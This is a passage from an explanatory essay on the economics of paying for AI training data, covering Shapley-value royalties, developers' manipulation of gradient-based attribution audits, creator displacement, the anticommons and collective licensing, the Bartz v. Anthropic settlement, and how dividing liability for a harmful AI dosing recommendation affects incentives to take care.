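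### Copies and derived data

Owners can also increase their payment by registering copies of their data. Suppose two owners hold the same archive, which is worth 60 to the model, so each earns 30. If one of them registers a second copy under another name, the 60 is split three ways, and that owner collects 40 while the other gets 20. Wang, Deng and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

A company might legitimately paraphrase an archive to make synthetic training data. In *Rethinking Data Value*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) object that the ordinary Shapley value includes orders in which the paraphrase arrives before the original, which is impossible. In their experiments, including these orders shifted value from useful original data to redundant derivatives. Their alternative allows only orders that match how the data was produced, so a paraphrase that adds nothing gets no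 credit. This method depends on honest records of where each dataset came from.

Copies also affect who takes part. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that divides a fixed budget among creators, who join only if the payment covers their private cost. If the platform divides the budget by Shapley value, there may be no stable set of participants, because each time one creator joins or leaves, another wants to join or leave in response. Paying each creator only for what they add to the whole group always allows a stable outcome, at least when extra contributions have diminishing returns. If each creator's cost is also a small part of the budget, the platform gets at least about half the most value the budget could buy.

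If two owners supply identical archives, this rule pays neither of them while both take part. If one leaves, it pays the other in full. That suits the platform, which has no use for a second copy, but it is hard to call fair to the owner who left. The rule that treats past contributors evenly may therefore differ from the rule that attracts new ones.

### Payment schemes in 2026

Most deals between AI companies and publishers, including OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and News Corp, still use fixed fees. Fixed fees don't require estimating what each source contributed, but only owners large enough to negotiate get them, and licensing becomes difficult when many owners must agree. Shutterstock's Contributor Fund pays photographers for training data by the volume they contributed. Payments by volume are easy to calculate, but they may tempt contributors to submit many AI-generated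 images. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, launched in a private test in 2025, lets a website charge AI companies a flat price for each page request.

In May 2026, Parallel Web Systems launched Index, a scheme that pays for the web pages AI agents read while working on a task, but not for training data. The company estimates each source's Shapley value in the finished work and pays more for content that is hard to replace or that agents use in valuable tasks (Parallel, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the launch partners include The Atlantic, PitchBook and Fortune itself, and that Index at first covers only agents using Parallel's own tools.

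A Shapley estimate is much more practical here than for training data, because Parallel could rerun an agent without one article in minutes instead of doing a new training run. But an agent may consult hundreds of pages, and somebody has to put a value on a legal memo or a market report. Parallel's announcement gives no formula for this. Parallel both measures the contributions and pays for them. A publisher can see how often agents used its pages, but to check its payment it would also need to know how Parallel values the tasks and compares groups of sources.

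### How a developer can lower the payments

An independent auditor may not solve that problem. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, found that a developer could reduce what it owed even when the auditor had every advantage. They call attribution-based compensation "incentive-incompatible" in their subtitle, which means that a party following the rules in its own interest defeats their purpose.

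In this set-up, the auditor holds genuine copies of the data, examines the exact model that users receive, and chooses the attribution method. The developer cannot see the method or its scores, and can only do what developers normally do after initial training, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and unlearning (training that makes a model worse at selected data).

Both operations exploit a weakness in gradient-based attribution. Examples the model has learned well have small gradients, because there is little left to correct, while poorly learned examples have large ones. Large gradients can dominate the scores, as Choe and colleagues had already noticed. Fine-tuning on authors' books therefore makes those books look less influential, and unlearning the developer's own books makes those look more influential.

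Keating and colleagues trained a model with 11 million parameters on 20 copyright-free books from Project Gutenberg. They treated five books as free to the developer and the other 15 as books whose authors had to be paid, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books. The model continued 200 excerpts, 10 from each book. At five points in each continuation, the auditor picked the 1,000 most influential training examples and divided the payment equally among them.

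| Training after the initial run | Next-character accuracy on authors' books | Continuations matched to the right book | Authors' share of $1 (TRAK) | Authors' share of $1 (LoGra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 67.4% | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Fine-tuning on authors' books | 60.5% | 82.4% | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| Fine-tuning and weak unlearning | 58.0% | 79.2% | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| Fine-tuning and strong unlearning | 48.4% | 82.1% | $0.26 | $0.60 |

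GPT-4o matched each continuation to the one of the 20 books it sounded like. With strong unlearning, the authors' payments fell by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra. The author who lost most under TRAK went from 13 cents to 1 cent. In a separate demonstration, a model was trained on the *Star Wars* screenplay and *Romeo and Juliet*. It kept producing text about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share fell from 45 cents to 10 and the attribution moved to Shakespeare.

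The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but the largest cuts in payments came with a large loss of accuracy. Keating and colleagues emphasise that the model kept the authors' style, yet its accuracy on those authors' text fell from 68.1% to 48.4%, probably in part because it had memorised the training passages. A company selling a useful model might not accept that loss. Fine-tuning alone reduced accuracy less, but it cut payments by only 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra. A company would also find it hard to explain unlearning Shakespeare, since companies normally use unlearning to remove private or dangerous material. The model was tiny by current standards, and Keating and colleagues do not claim that every attribution scheme has this flaw. Methods that retrain the model without a source do not rely on gradients, so this trick should not work on them.

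Suppliers can cheat too. Keating and colleagues cite earlier work in which the owners of the data manipulate it to raise their own scores.

### When payment costs creators their sales

Honest payments can also change what a platform sells. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside content from an AI trained on both. Customers differ in taste, and the AI can match any taste exactly. Each creator pays a fixed cost to stay on the platform and takes her training data with her if she leaves.

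Without payment for data, the creators earn only from sales. The platform must keep the price of their work low enough for the weaker creator to sell something, or she will leave and the AI will get worse. If the platform has to share its AI revenue with the creators, that income covers the weaker creator's costs. The platform can then raise the price of human work, and her customers switch to the AI.

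In the example that Luo and colleagues plot, their equations give the AI 60% of customers, the better creator 35% and the weaker one 5% when there is no payment for data. With payment, the AI serves 92.5%, the better creator 7.5% and the weaker one nobody. The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases, but the price of human work rises from 0.35 to 0.625 in the model's units.

Both creators are nevertheless better off. The weaker one earns about 15 times as much from the platform as before, all of it from data. Customers are worse off, because human work costs more and the AI's price equals the full value of its content to them. The platform's profit falls from about 0.43 to 0.39, so in this example it would pay for data only if the law required it. When creators' costs are higher, the platform may pay voluntarily.

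The result depends on one platform setting a single price for all human work, both creators selling before the AI arrived, and the AI earning nothing without their data. The AI must also be worse off when a creator leaves, which is plausible if the platform needs fresh material or a renewable licence, but not if the model keeps everything it learned. When prompting the AI takes enough effort, the weaker creator gets some customers back.

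How the platform divides the money also affects which creators can stay. The main model splits the creators' part of the AI revenue equally, so a creator whose data adds little can still live on it. If the platform paid by contribution to quality, that creator might not earn enough to stay. A Shapley royalty would probably have the same effect, so the more precisely a scheme pays for contribution, the less it protects creators whose sales have gone and whose data adds little. Luo and colleagues' model is theoretical and uses no data from real platforms, so it is better evidence that this side effect could occur than of how large it would be.

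### Tracing a harmful output

The same methods could in principle assign blame. Park and colleagues list the detection of poisoned or mislabelled data as one use of attribution. In the clinic case, an investigator could score every patient record for its influence on the wrong dose. If the supplier's mislabelled records scored highest, that would be evidence that the dose would have been different without them, which is close to what the but-for test requires.

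An influence score would not be strong evidence by itself, because it estimates the effect of removing a record and can be wrong for any one output, even if the method does well on average. To check the result, the developer could retrain the model several times on corrected records and see whether the wrong dose disappeared. This is realistic for a small medical model but very expensive for a large general one. The harm might also come from thousands of records that each had a tiny effect, so that no single source would stand out.

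Data attribution also assigns shares of the wrong recommendation only to the training records, so the skipped test and the silent warning get no score. It could therefore help fill in the supplier's part of the clinic table but could not produce the supplier's $195,000 share.

The investigator would need the exact model that recommended the dose and the records it was trained on. The developer holds both, and it has a reason to want the supplier's records to look influential. Keating and colleagues' results suggest that later training could make them look that way, since unlearning the records would tend to raise their scores. The developer would need to have saved an unaltered copy of the model from the day of the injury, and someone else would need to be able to check that copy.

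## When many owners can each refuse: the anticommons

A developer can pay data suppliers only if they agree to supply, and agreement becomes harder to reach as more people can refuse. An anticommons is a resource that goes underused because many owners can each refuse its use. Michael Heller's *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998) uses the idea to explain why many Moscow shops stood empty while street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. Different bodies could hold the rights to lease a shop, collect its rent and occupy it, so a trader needed them all to agree.

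In a commons, such as a shared pasture, many people may use the resource and nobody can keep the others out, so they overuse it. Heller described the reverse case, the anticommons, in which many owners can each keep the others out, so they underuse the resource. He also warned that once rights have been scattered, reuniting them can be slow and difficult.

Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg applied the idea to medicine in *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998). They feared that companies would patent separate fragments of genes, so that a drug maker would need a licence for each one. They also worried about owners of research tools who demanded a share of sales of anything their customers later discovered. Owners might fail to reach a deal because bargaining over many small rights is expensive, universities and companies want different things, and people tend to overrate their own patents.

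### How separate owners set prices

In *Symmetric Tragedies*, Buchanan and Yoon (2000) turned Heller's idea into a simple model. Drivers need two tickets to use a parking lot near a village, a green one from one owner and a red one from another. Each owner sets the price of one ticket without consulting the other.

Suppose there are n owners and the total price of all the tickets is P. Measure use so that it equals 1 − P, which means that the lot is full when parking is free and empty when the total price reaches 1. An owner who charges p earns p(1 − P). Raising p slightly brings in more from the remaining drivers, in proportion to 1 − P, but loses some drivers, each of whom would have paid p. The two effects balance when p = 1 − P. Every owner therefore charges the same price, and since P = np,

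p = 1 − np, so p = 1/(n + 1)

Use is also 1/(n + 1), and the owners' joint revenue is n/(n + 1)².

| Owners | Price each charges | Total price | Use | Joint revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Ten owners each charge much less than a single owner would, but their combined price drives away most of the customers, and together they earn a third as much. This happens because each owner ignores the revenue the others lose when she raises her price. If two owners each charged 0.25, each would earn 0.125. If one then raised her price to 0.375, she would earn 0.141, but the other's revenue would fall to 0.094. The French economist Augustin Cournot had found the same pattern in 1838 for separate sellers of the copper and zinc used to make brass.

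If ten people could all use the lot and none could exclude the others, they would fill ten elevenths of it, and crowding would reduce its total value to 0.083, the same as when ten owners can each refuse access. Buchanan and Yoon note that the two values match exactly only when demand is a straight line. They also assume that the owners cannot agree on a joint price, although all of them would gain from one.

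The parking lot model differs from data licensing in two ways. First, a driver can get a refund on one ticket if the other turns out to be too expensive, but a developer who has bought nine licences may be unable to get the money back if the tenth owner asks too much. Second, a parking lot gets crowded, so half-full is the best level of use, whereas one developer's copy of an archive takes nothing away from another's. Even a single owner who charges 0.5 therefore keeps out developers who could have used the archive without harming anyone, although the income may pay for the next archive.

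### Laboratory tests and patent studies

Experiments suggest that people price at least as badly as the theory predicts. In *Putting Humpty Dumpty Back Together* (2006), Depoorter and Vanneste found that people who owned parts of a resource asked for more in total than someone who owned all of it. The losses grew with the number of owners and with how much the parts depended on one another. In *From "Tragedy" to "Disaster"* (2006), Vanneste, Van Hiel and colleagues compared the tragedies of the commons and the anticommons. Participants behaved more selfishly when they could exclude others than when they shared a right of use, even though the theory predicts equal waste. These results may not apply to companies, which have lawyers and years to negotiate.

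Studies of real patents disagree. Murray and Stern (2007), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, examined 169 discoveries that scientists had both published and patented. Patent offices usually grant a patent some years after the paper appears, so Murray and Stern could compare citations to the same paper before and after the grant, using similar unpatented papers as a control. Citations fell by about 10 to 20% after the grant. The effect is modest, and citations only roughly measure how much research builds on a discovery.

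Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2005) surveyed several hundred academic biomedical researchers for *View from the Bench*. Only about 1% reported that someone else's patent had delayed a project by more than a month, and none had abandoned a project for that reason. One explanation is that only about 5% regularly checked for patents. The researchers had much more trouble getting physical materials, such as cell lines, from other laboratories, which turned down nearly a fifth of their requests. Withholding a sample is easier than enforcing a patent, because a patent owner has to discover the infringement and sue.

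*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) found that cancelling a patent raised later citations to it by about 50% on average. The study compared cases heard by different judges at a US appeals court, which assigns judges at random and where some are more inclined than others to strike patents down. The effect came from computing, electronics and medical instruments, where one product may combine many patents with different owners, and there was no clear effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. Much of the increase came from small firms building on the patents of large ones.

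In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) studied patents on human genes, the field that had worried Heller and Eisenberg. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones, and also used differences in leniency among patent examiners. On average, patents made no important difference to later scientific publications, clinical trials or diagnostic tests.

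These findings can all be true. Sampat and Williams measured the effect of patenting a gene, not the effect of needing permission from twenty owners to make one product. Galasso and Schankerman came closer to testing the anticommons and found the largest effects where ownership was most fragmented. Walsh and colleagues' survey also indicates that an owner's right to refuse matters little if users can ignore it without consequences.

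Copyright offers a more direct test. Galasso and Caoui (2025), in *Fractional Ownership and Copyright Licensing*, found that the average number of songwriters and publishers per song tripled between 1958 and 2021. Songs with more divided ownership were less likely to be licensed for films, even after controlling for many other differences between songs. When a group led by Sony bought EMI Music Publishing in 2012, some songs ended up with fewer separate owners, and licensing of those songs rose by more than the merger alone would explain.

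Under American law, any co-owner of a copyright may by default license the whole work without the others' permission but must then pay them their share, according to Project DISCO, a technology-industry policy blog. Co-owners of songs often give up this rule by contract, so a user must get permission from all of them.

### Does a developer need every owner?

The pricing model assumes that a user needs every permission. A film director may need one particular song, but a company training a general language model can usually leave out a particular novel. If several archives are close substitutes, their owners compete, so adding owners lowers prices.

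Some data does fit the anticommons model. A developer building a dosing assistant like the one in the clinic case might need a hospital's treatment records, a laboratory's test results and a pharmacy's prescriptions for the same patients. If any of the three refused, the other two sets of records would lose much of their value.

For general models, the difficulty is usually the cost of finding and paying millions of owners, even if none of them is indispensable. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, warns that a market based on individual licences may give developers too little data. Developers may deal with only a few large owners to keep costs down, which makes the data less representative. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* cites a count of more than 79 licensing agreements between March 2023 and February 2025,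 and says that only well-funded developers can make such agreements. Stephens reports in *Litigation vs. Licensing for AI Training* that a centre at the University of Glasgow has since documented 274 deals.

European Union law allows commercial data mining of works that a developer can lawfully access, unless the owner opts out. An owner who cannot be found therefore does not block the mining. But owners who say nothing earn nothing from it, and those who opt out earn something only if a developer then negotiates with them. Peukert considers this the worst of four policies, because opt-outs shrink the supply of existing data while nobody pays for new work.

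### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over the books it had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully obtained millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

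Anthropic could hardly have negotiated 482,000 separate deals. A class action let a few plaintiffs bargain for everyone, and owners who did nothing stayed in the class. An owner who disliked the terms could leave but could not stop the others from settling.

The price is poor evidence of what a book is worth as training data. Under American law, a copyright owner who chooses not to prove actual losses can normally recover at least $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic was paying to avoid that risk, and it paid the same amount for an obscure manual as for a bestseller. The settlement also covered only past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

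A smaller version of the anticommons appeared when the settlement money had to be divided, because an author and a publisher may both have rights in one book. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, co-claimants who disagree about their shares can submit evidence, and the administrator holds back the money for that book while the dispute continues. Payments for undisputed books can go ahead, and the administrator expected to send the first of them by 15 November 2026.

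The law remains uncertain for other developers. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a different judge found that Meta's training on books from pirate sites was fair use, the American exception that permits some unlicensed copying. The judge added that authors with better evidence might have won. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Market Design for AI* that such case-by-case rulings give creators and developers little guidance in advance. Agreeing on a price for permission is hard when neither side knows whether the developer needs it.

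### When the buyer has the power

Clear rights might not be enough either. Supporters of strong copyright often expect that creators who own their data will bargain with AI companies to reach an efficient result. The usual objection is that bargaining with millions of people costs too much. Dai and colleagues assume that bargaining costs nothing and still find that creators do too little work.

Their model has many creators and one AI company. A creator's effort makes her work more accurate and so more useful for training, but each extra unit of effort costs her more than the last. The company sets a price per unit of effort, and each creator decides how much effort to make. If the company is allowed to take everything for free, the price is zero and nobody makes any effort.

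Suppose a creator's work doesn't build on anyone else's, and each unit of her effort is worth 1 to the company. If h units of effort cost her h²/2, their combined gain is largest at h = 1, where the work is worth 1 and costs her 0.5. But if the company pays her p per unit, she supplies only p units, so the company earns p − p², which is largest at p = 0.5. She then does only half the work that would maximize their combined gain. The company gains 0.25 and she gains 0.125 after subtracting the cost of her effort, for a total of 0.375 instead of the possible 0.5.

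Creators who follow common trends fall less far short of the ideal amount of effort. Their work overlaps, so the ideal amount for each of them is already small, and cutting it further quickly makes the AI worse. In a large market made up entirely of such creators, each supplies about 79% of the ideal amount. Dai and colleagues call the larger shortfall among original creators the originality penalty. They do not claim that the company pays original creators a lower price.

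They also expect the problem to worsen over time. As the AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more, and their work becomes more alike and less valuable for training. The price the company pays for work falls, original creators may leave, and the AI's quality then reaches a limit that more ordinary work cannot raise. This part of the model assumes that the company pays everyone the same price because it cannot tell which work is original. If it could, it would keep paying the original creators.

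This is nearly the reverse of the anticommons, because the creators have too little power over the price, whereas each owner of the parking lot has too much. The model exaggerates by assuming a single buyer. Several large developers compete for data, which should bid up the price, although a few large buyers would still have some power to hold it down. The model also describes payment for new effort, whereas many licensing deals are for existing archives.

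The proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all the creators together. In the example, it could charge the company the full price of 1 per unit, so that the creator does the right amount of work. The company would then make no profit, or a loss if it also had to cover the intermediary's costs, so the intermediary adds a fixed payment to or from the company. If the two sides had equal bargaining power and the intermediary cost nothing to run, it would return 0.25 to the company from the creator's earnings. The creator would keep 0.25, twice what she earned before, and the company would still earn 0.25.

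The intermediary divides what it collects according to each creator's contribution, which requires a measurement method like those discussed in the previous section. Dai and colleagues assume that the intermediary already knows how original each creator is, and they present the scheme as a benchmark that still needs work. They also think the scheme would probably need an antitrust exemption, because the creators would be setting prices together.

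### Pools, licences and fair use

In a patent pool, owners license their patents together for one price. If the ten owners in the parking lot example formed a pool, the total price would fall from 0.909 to 0.5, which would benefit drivers, and each owner would earn 0.025 instead of 0.008.

However, an owner would earn even more by staying out while the others joined. If nine owners formed a pool and one did not, the lot would have two sellers, each charging a third. The holdout would earn 0.111 alone, while the nine would share 0.111, or about 0.012 each. Holdouts are easier to manage in small groups. The pools for sewing machine patents, formed in 1856, and for patents on the MPEG-2 video standard, formed in 1997, each began with fewer than ten owners.

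By contrast, a pool of substitutes raises prices. If ten archives are interchangeable, their owners compete until they agree to sell together. Courts would normally call that agreement a cartel, but Dai and colleagues intend the pool partly to raise the price, because they think the buyer has pushed it too low. So whether a joint licence would make training data cheaper or more expensive depends on how easily developers can replace one source with another.

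Collective licensing works like a pool for copyright. ASCAP, for example, represents American songwriters and music publishers, sells permission to use many works and divides the money among its members. Gervais and Finlay (2026) argue in *Collective Management* that such organisations are well placed to do the same for AI. Their paper was published by the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences of this kind. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* describes Real Simple Licensing, a new scheme that lets websites state their terms in a form that software can read and includes a collective body to negotiate and collect royalties. The National Law Review reports a proposed British licence that would pay writers and publishers through their existing societies.

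Others doubt that collective licensing can work for AI training. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson examined the idea in a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026) report her view in *At the boundary*, their introduction to the issue: large publishers may manage to negotiate licences, but transaction costs make collective licensing for individual authors infeasible without some intervention. The legal scholar Matthew Sag also argues that ASCAP's approach does not transfer to model training. One difference is that a radio station can count how often it plays a song, whereas a model has no comparable record of using a book.

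There may also be too many collectives. Stephens, in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, notes that Canada's Copyright Board lists 36, while a radio station deals with only a handful. A developer who wanted text, music and pictures might have to bargain with dozens, each charging without regard to the others. By contrast, *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* observes that a few large publishers already dominate scientific publishing, which leaves developers in a weak position, and that researchers seldom receive any money directly for their papers. Another layer of joint selling there would not help developers or researchers much.

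Under a compulsory licence, owners cannot refuse, and developers may use any covered work if they pay a rate set by a public authority. American law already allows this for new recordings of published songs. Owners can no longer gain leverage by holding out, and they compete over the rate in hearings instead of negotiations. In Peukert's model, this policy does best under most assumptions, because developers get broad access and creators still have a reason to produce new work. Users of AI products bear most of the royalty, so a rate set too high would hurt them as well as developers. Dai and colleagues add that an authority can now use book sales or subscriptions to set the rate, but will have less evidence if supplying AI models becomes the main market for new writing.

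Fair use removes both the owners' right to refuse and their right to payment. They can then withhold their work only by practical means, such as paywalls or blocking web crawlers. These measures favour large publishers with valuable archives over individuals who post in public.

The remedies also affect one another. ProMarket points out that the feasibility of licensing may influence whether courts find training to be fair use. Courts consider, among other things, harm to the market for the work, and an owner can more easily show a lost licence fee if a working licence exists. Copyright owners therefore have a reason to set up collective schemes even before those schemes earn much, and developers have a reason to insist that such schemes could never work.

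## Why dividing a penalty weakens the reason to take care

Contributors may do their parts poorly even after agreeing on a price. Each normally supplies all of its own effort but shares the benefit with others, so it has a reason to do too little. Dividing a penalty can cause the same problem. If three companies will split the bill for an accident, each pays in full for its own precautions, but much of the money saved by preventing the accident goes to the other two.

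### Holmström's theorem

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) proves that no rule for sharing a team's output gives every member a reason to choose the efficient effort, unless the team has only one member. The efficient efforts are those that make output minus the combined cost of effort as large as possible. The proof assumes that everyone can see the total output but nobody can see how much effort each person made, so each person's pay can depend only on the total. It also assumes that the payments add up to the total output, a condition called budget balance.

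A simple version of the proof assumes that pay changes smoothly with output. At the efficient efforts, a little more work from any member would add exactly as much to output as it cost her. She will work that hard for her own benefit only if she receives everything that her last bit of effort adds, so her pay must rise by a full dollar when output rises by a dollar. If this is true of all n members, their combined pay must rise by n dollars, but they have only one extra dollar to share. In symbols, where aᵢ is member i's effort, cᵢ its cost and sᵢ(x) her pay:

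efficiency: ∂x/∂aᵢ = cᵢ′(aᵢ)

self-interest: sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = cᵢ′(aᵢ)

Together these require sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every member, whereas budget balance requires the n values of sᵢ′(x) to add up to 1.

The simple proof does not cover rules with sudden jumps, such as a bonus that disappears when output falls slightly short of a target. The lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) give a proof that does. Suppose output falls short of the efficient level by a small amount ε. Any one of the n members could have caused this alone, saving effort worth about ε. Since nobody knows who did it, the rule must cut each member's pay by at least that much to deter her. Total pay must therefore fall by about nε, but output has fallen by only ε.

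The loss from dividing output can be large. Suppose each unit of effort adds 1 to output, and supplying e units costs a member e²/2. The total gain, output minus cost, is largest when each member supplies one unit. Three members then produce 3 at a cost of 1.5, for a gain of 1.5. If they split the output equally, each member receives only a third of what she adds, so she supplies a third of a unit, and the total gain falls to 0.83. With ten members, equal shares reduce the gain from 5 to 0.95.

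### Letting an outsider keep the money

The team can do better if its members sometimes receive less in total than they produce. Border describes a rule that pays each member a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. In the three-person example, the bonus could be 0.9 for an output of 3. Each member spends 0.5 on effort to earn it, and loses it if she slacks at all. But if all three expect the others to do nothing, nobody will work, since one member would have to spend 4.5 on effort to reach the target alone.

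Somebody outside the team has to keep the output when the members miss the target. Holmström gave this role to a principal, such as the owner of a firm, and suggested that having one gives firms that partly separate ownership from labour an advantage over partnerships. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal objected in 1984 that such an outsider profits from failure. The owner in the example keeps 0.3 when the team succeeds and almost 3 when it narrowly fails, so she could secretly pay one member a little over 0.9 to miss the target and still keep far more than 0.3.

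Other ways around the theorem change one of its assumptions. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, considers members who dislike risk. His "massacre" contract punishes all but one member when output is low. The remaining member can receive what the others lose, so no money leaves the team, and the risk of being punished can be enough to keep everyone working.

*Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, allows for several measures of output. Budget balance and efficient effort are then nearly always compatible if the number of measures is greater than the members' total number of tasks divided by n − 1, where n is the number of members. Three members with one task each need two measures. More measures make it easier to tell who did not cause a failure, and that person can receive the fines. For AI, this is a reason to test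 the training records separately from the finished model.

### The clinic case with costs of care

A court usually knows more than the team in Holmström's model, because it can investigate who was careless, but dividing the loss can still weaken the reason to take care. Suppose careful work in the clinic case would have cost the supplier $200,000, the developer $400,000 and the clinic $350,000. The total cost of an outcome is the harm plus whatever the careful parties spent.

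| Careless parties | Harm | Cost of the others' care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Supplier | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| Developer | 90 | 550 | 640 |
| Clinic | 180 | 600 | 780 |
| Supplier and developer | 360 | 350 | 710 |
| Supplier and clinic | 180 | 400 | 580 |
| Developer and clinic | 450 | 200 | 650 |
| All three | 900 | 0 | 900 |

In the best outcome, only the developer takes care. The developer's test catches the supplier's mislabelled records, and the clinic's silent warning then does too little harm to justify spending 350 to fix it.

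Suppose careful parties pay nothing toward the loss and careless ones divide it by their Shapley values. Each party's share is largest when everyone is careless, but it is still smaller than the cost of care. The supplier would pay 195 instead of 200, the developer 375 instead of 400, and the clinic 330 instead of 350. Each party therefore saves money by being careless, whatever the others do. In the only equilibrium, where no party could do better by changing its own choice, all three are careless and the total cost is 900.

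When the other two are careless, skipping the test saves the developer 400 and adds 720 to the harm. The developer pays 375 of that, and the supplier and the clinic pay the other 345. The example deliberately sets 400 and 375 close together, and the developer would have run a test costing 370. But for any cost between 375 and 460, the developer skips the test even though the cheapest outcome includes it.

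An alternative is to charge each careless party its full marginal harm, which is how much smaller the harm would have been if that party had been careful and the others had acted the same. If the other two are careless, the developer would owe 720 for skipping the test, so it runs the test. The supplier's bad records then add nothing to the harm and the clinic's silent warning adds 180, so neither has a reason to take care. The best outcome, in which only the developer takes care, is therefore an equilibrium.

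Unfortunately, it is not the only one. If the supplier and the clinic are both careful, skipping the test adds only 90, so the developer skips it. The supplier would then owe 270 if it were careless and the clinic 360, each slightly more than its own cost of care. No party would change its behaviour alone, and the total cost is 640.

The charges can also exceed the loss. If all three parties are careless, their leave-one-out charges total 1,710 for a loss of 900. The extra 810 must go to someone outside the group, because returning it to the three parties could weaken the deterrent again. In either equilibrium the charges equal the harm, so the surplus appears only if somebody makes a mistake. But courts would have to be willing to collect it, and tort law normally does not let victims recover more than they lost.

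### A negligence standard

Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose the court requires care only of the developer. If the developer skips its test, it owes the entire 900, so it spends 400 on the test instead. The supplier and the clinic owe nothing either way and remain careless. This is the only equilibrium. The total cost is 580, and nobody pays more than the loss. But because no one was negligent, the injured patient must bear the remaining 180.

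Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, found that negligence rules can lead each party to take efficient care when several people cause one injury, however the court divides the loss among those who are negligent. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, gives a short proof for two injurers. Suppose the court requires each to take the efficient amount of care. If one complies, the other would owe the whole loss if it were negligent, so it considers the full effect of its conduct and complies too.

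It is also impossible for both parties to be negligent. Each would have to be spending less on care and damages together than it would cost to comply. Their combined care plus the entire loss would then cost less than efficient care alone. This contradicts the definition of efficient care, which minimizes the sum of care and expected harm. The argument holds however the loss is divided between them.

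Negligence avoids Holmström's problem because the court looks at what each party did and not just at the result. It also leaves the loss with the victim when everyone complies, so the injurers' payments don't always have to add up to the harm. But the proof works only if the court sets the right standard. If the court in the clinic case requires care from all three parties, careful parties pay nothing and careless ones share the loss, which is the same rule under which they all chose to be careless. The proof fails there because care by all three costs 950, more than the 900 lost when nobody takes care.

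| Party required to take care | Who takes care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | 580 |
| Supplier | Supplier | 650 |
| Clinic | Clinic | 710 |
| All three, with Shapley shares | Nobody | 900 |

To choose the developer, a court would need to know what care costs each party and what would have happened under different combinations of care. Apart from the costs, the Shapley value requires much the same figures, but a court choosing one party does not have to know them as precisely. Changing an entry in the harm table by 50 would alter everyone's Shapley shares, but the developer would still run a 400 test to avoid paying 850 or 950. In this example, even choosing the wrong single party is much better than dividing the loss among all three.

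Weighting the Shapley shares by fault could also have worked. If the court treats the developer as twice as blameworthy as either of the others, the developer owes its own 90, two thirds of the 270 it causes with the supplier, two thirds of the 180 it causes with the clinic, and half of the 180 that arises only when all three are careless. That comes to 480, which is enough to make it run the test. The patient would also get the remaining 180 from the clinic. However, juries weigh blame rather than the cost of precautions, so they would only sometimes put enough of the loss on the right party.

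Real courts measure care imperfectly. Golding shows that if the court's errors are not too large and the parties cannot predict them, then for any sharing rule there is usually still a standard that produces efficient care. But that standard depends on the sharing rule, and careful parties will sometimes have to pay. When the parties know more than the court, the sharing rule matters more, and rules that let a defendant recover part of its payment from other negligent parties can work better than rules that do not.

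### When the division matters

The result also depends on a lone negligent party paying the whole loss. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, consider firms that dump waste at one landfill. If one firm is negligent, the other met the standard, and the negligent firm owes only a share in proportion to its waste, then neither firm pays the rest and the negligent firm dumps too much. In the clinic case, a developer that owed only its Shapley share of 375 would again skip the test, even if it were the only negligent party.

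Dividing the loss weakens the deterrent more generally under strict liability, where a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Suppose the damage from the landfill, in thousands of dollars, equals the square of the total tonnage, and two firms that split the cost by tonnage have each dumped 10 tons. An eleventh ton from one firm raises the damage from $400,000 to $441,000. That firm's bill rises by only $31,000, from $200,000 to $231,000, and the other firm pays the remaining $10,000 for waste it didn't dump.

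Kornhauser and Revesz concluded in an earlier article, *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), that several of the rules common-law courts use to divide damages are inefficient. The efficient alternative for strict liability is to charge each firm its marginal damage, which is 41 for the extra ton. Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson proposed this in 1991, but it collects more than the total damage, as in the clinic case.

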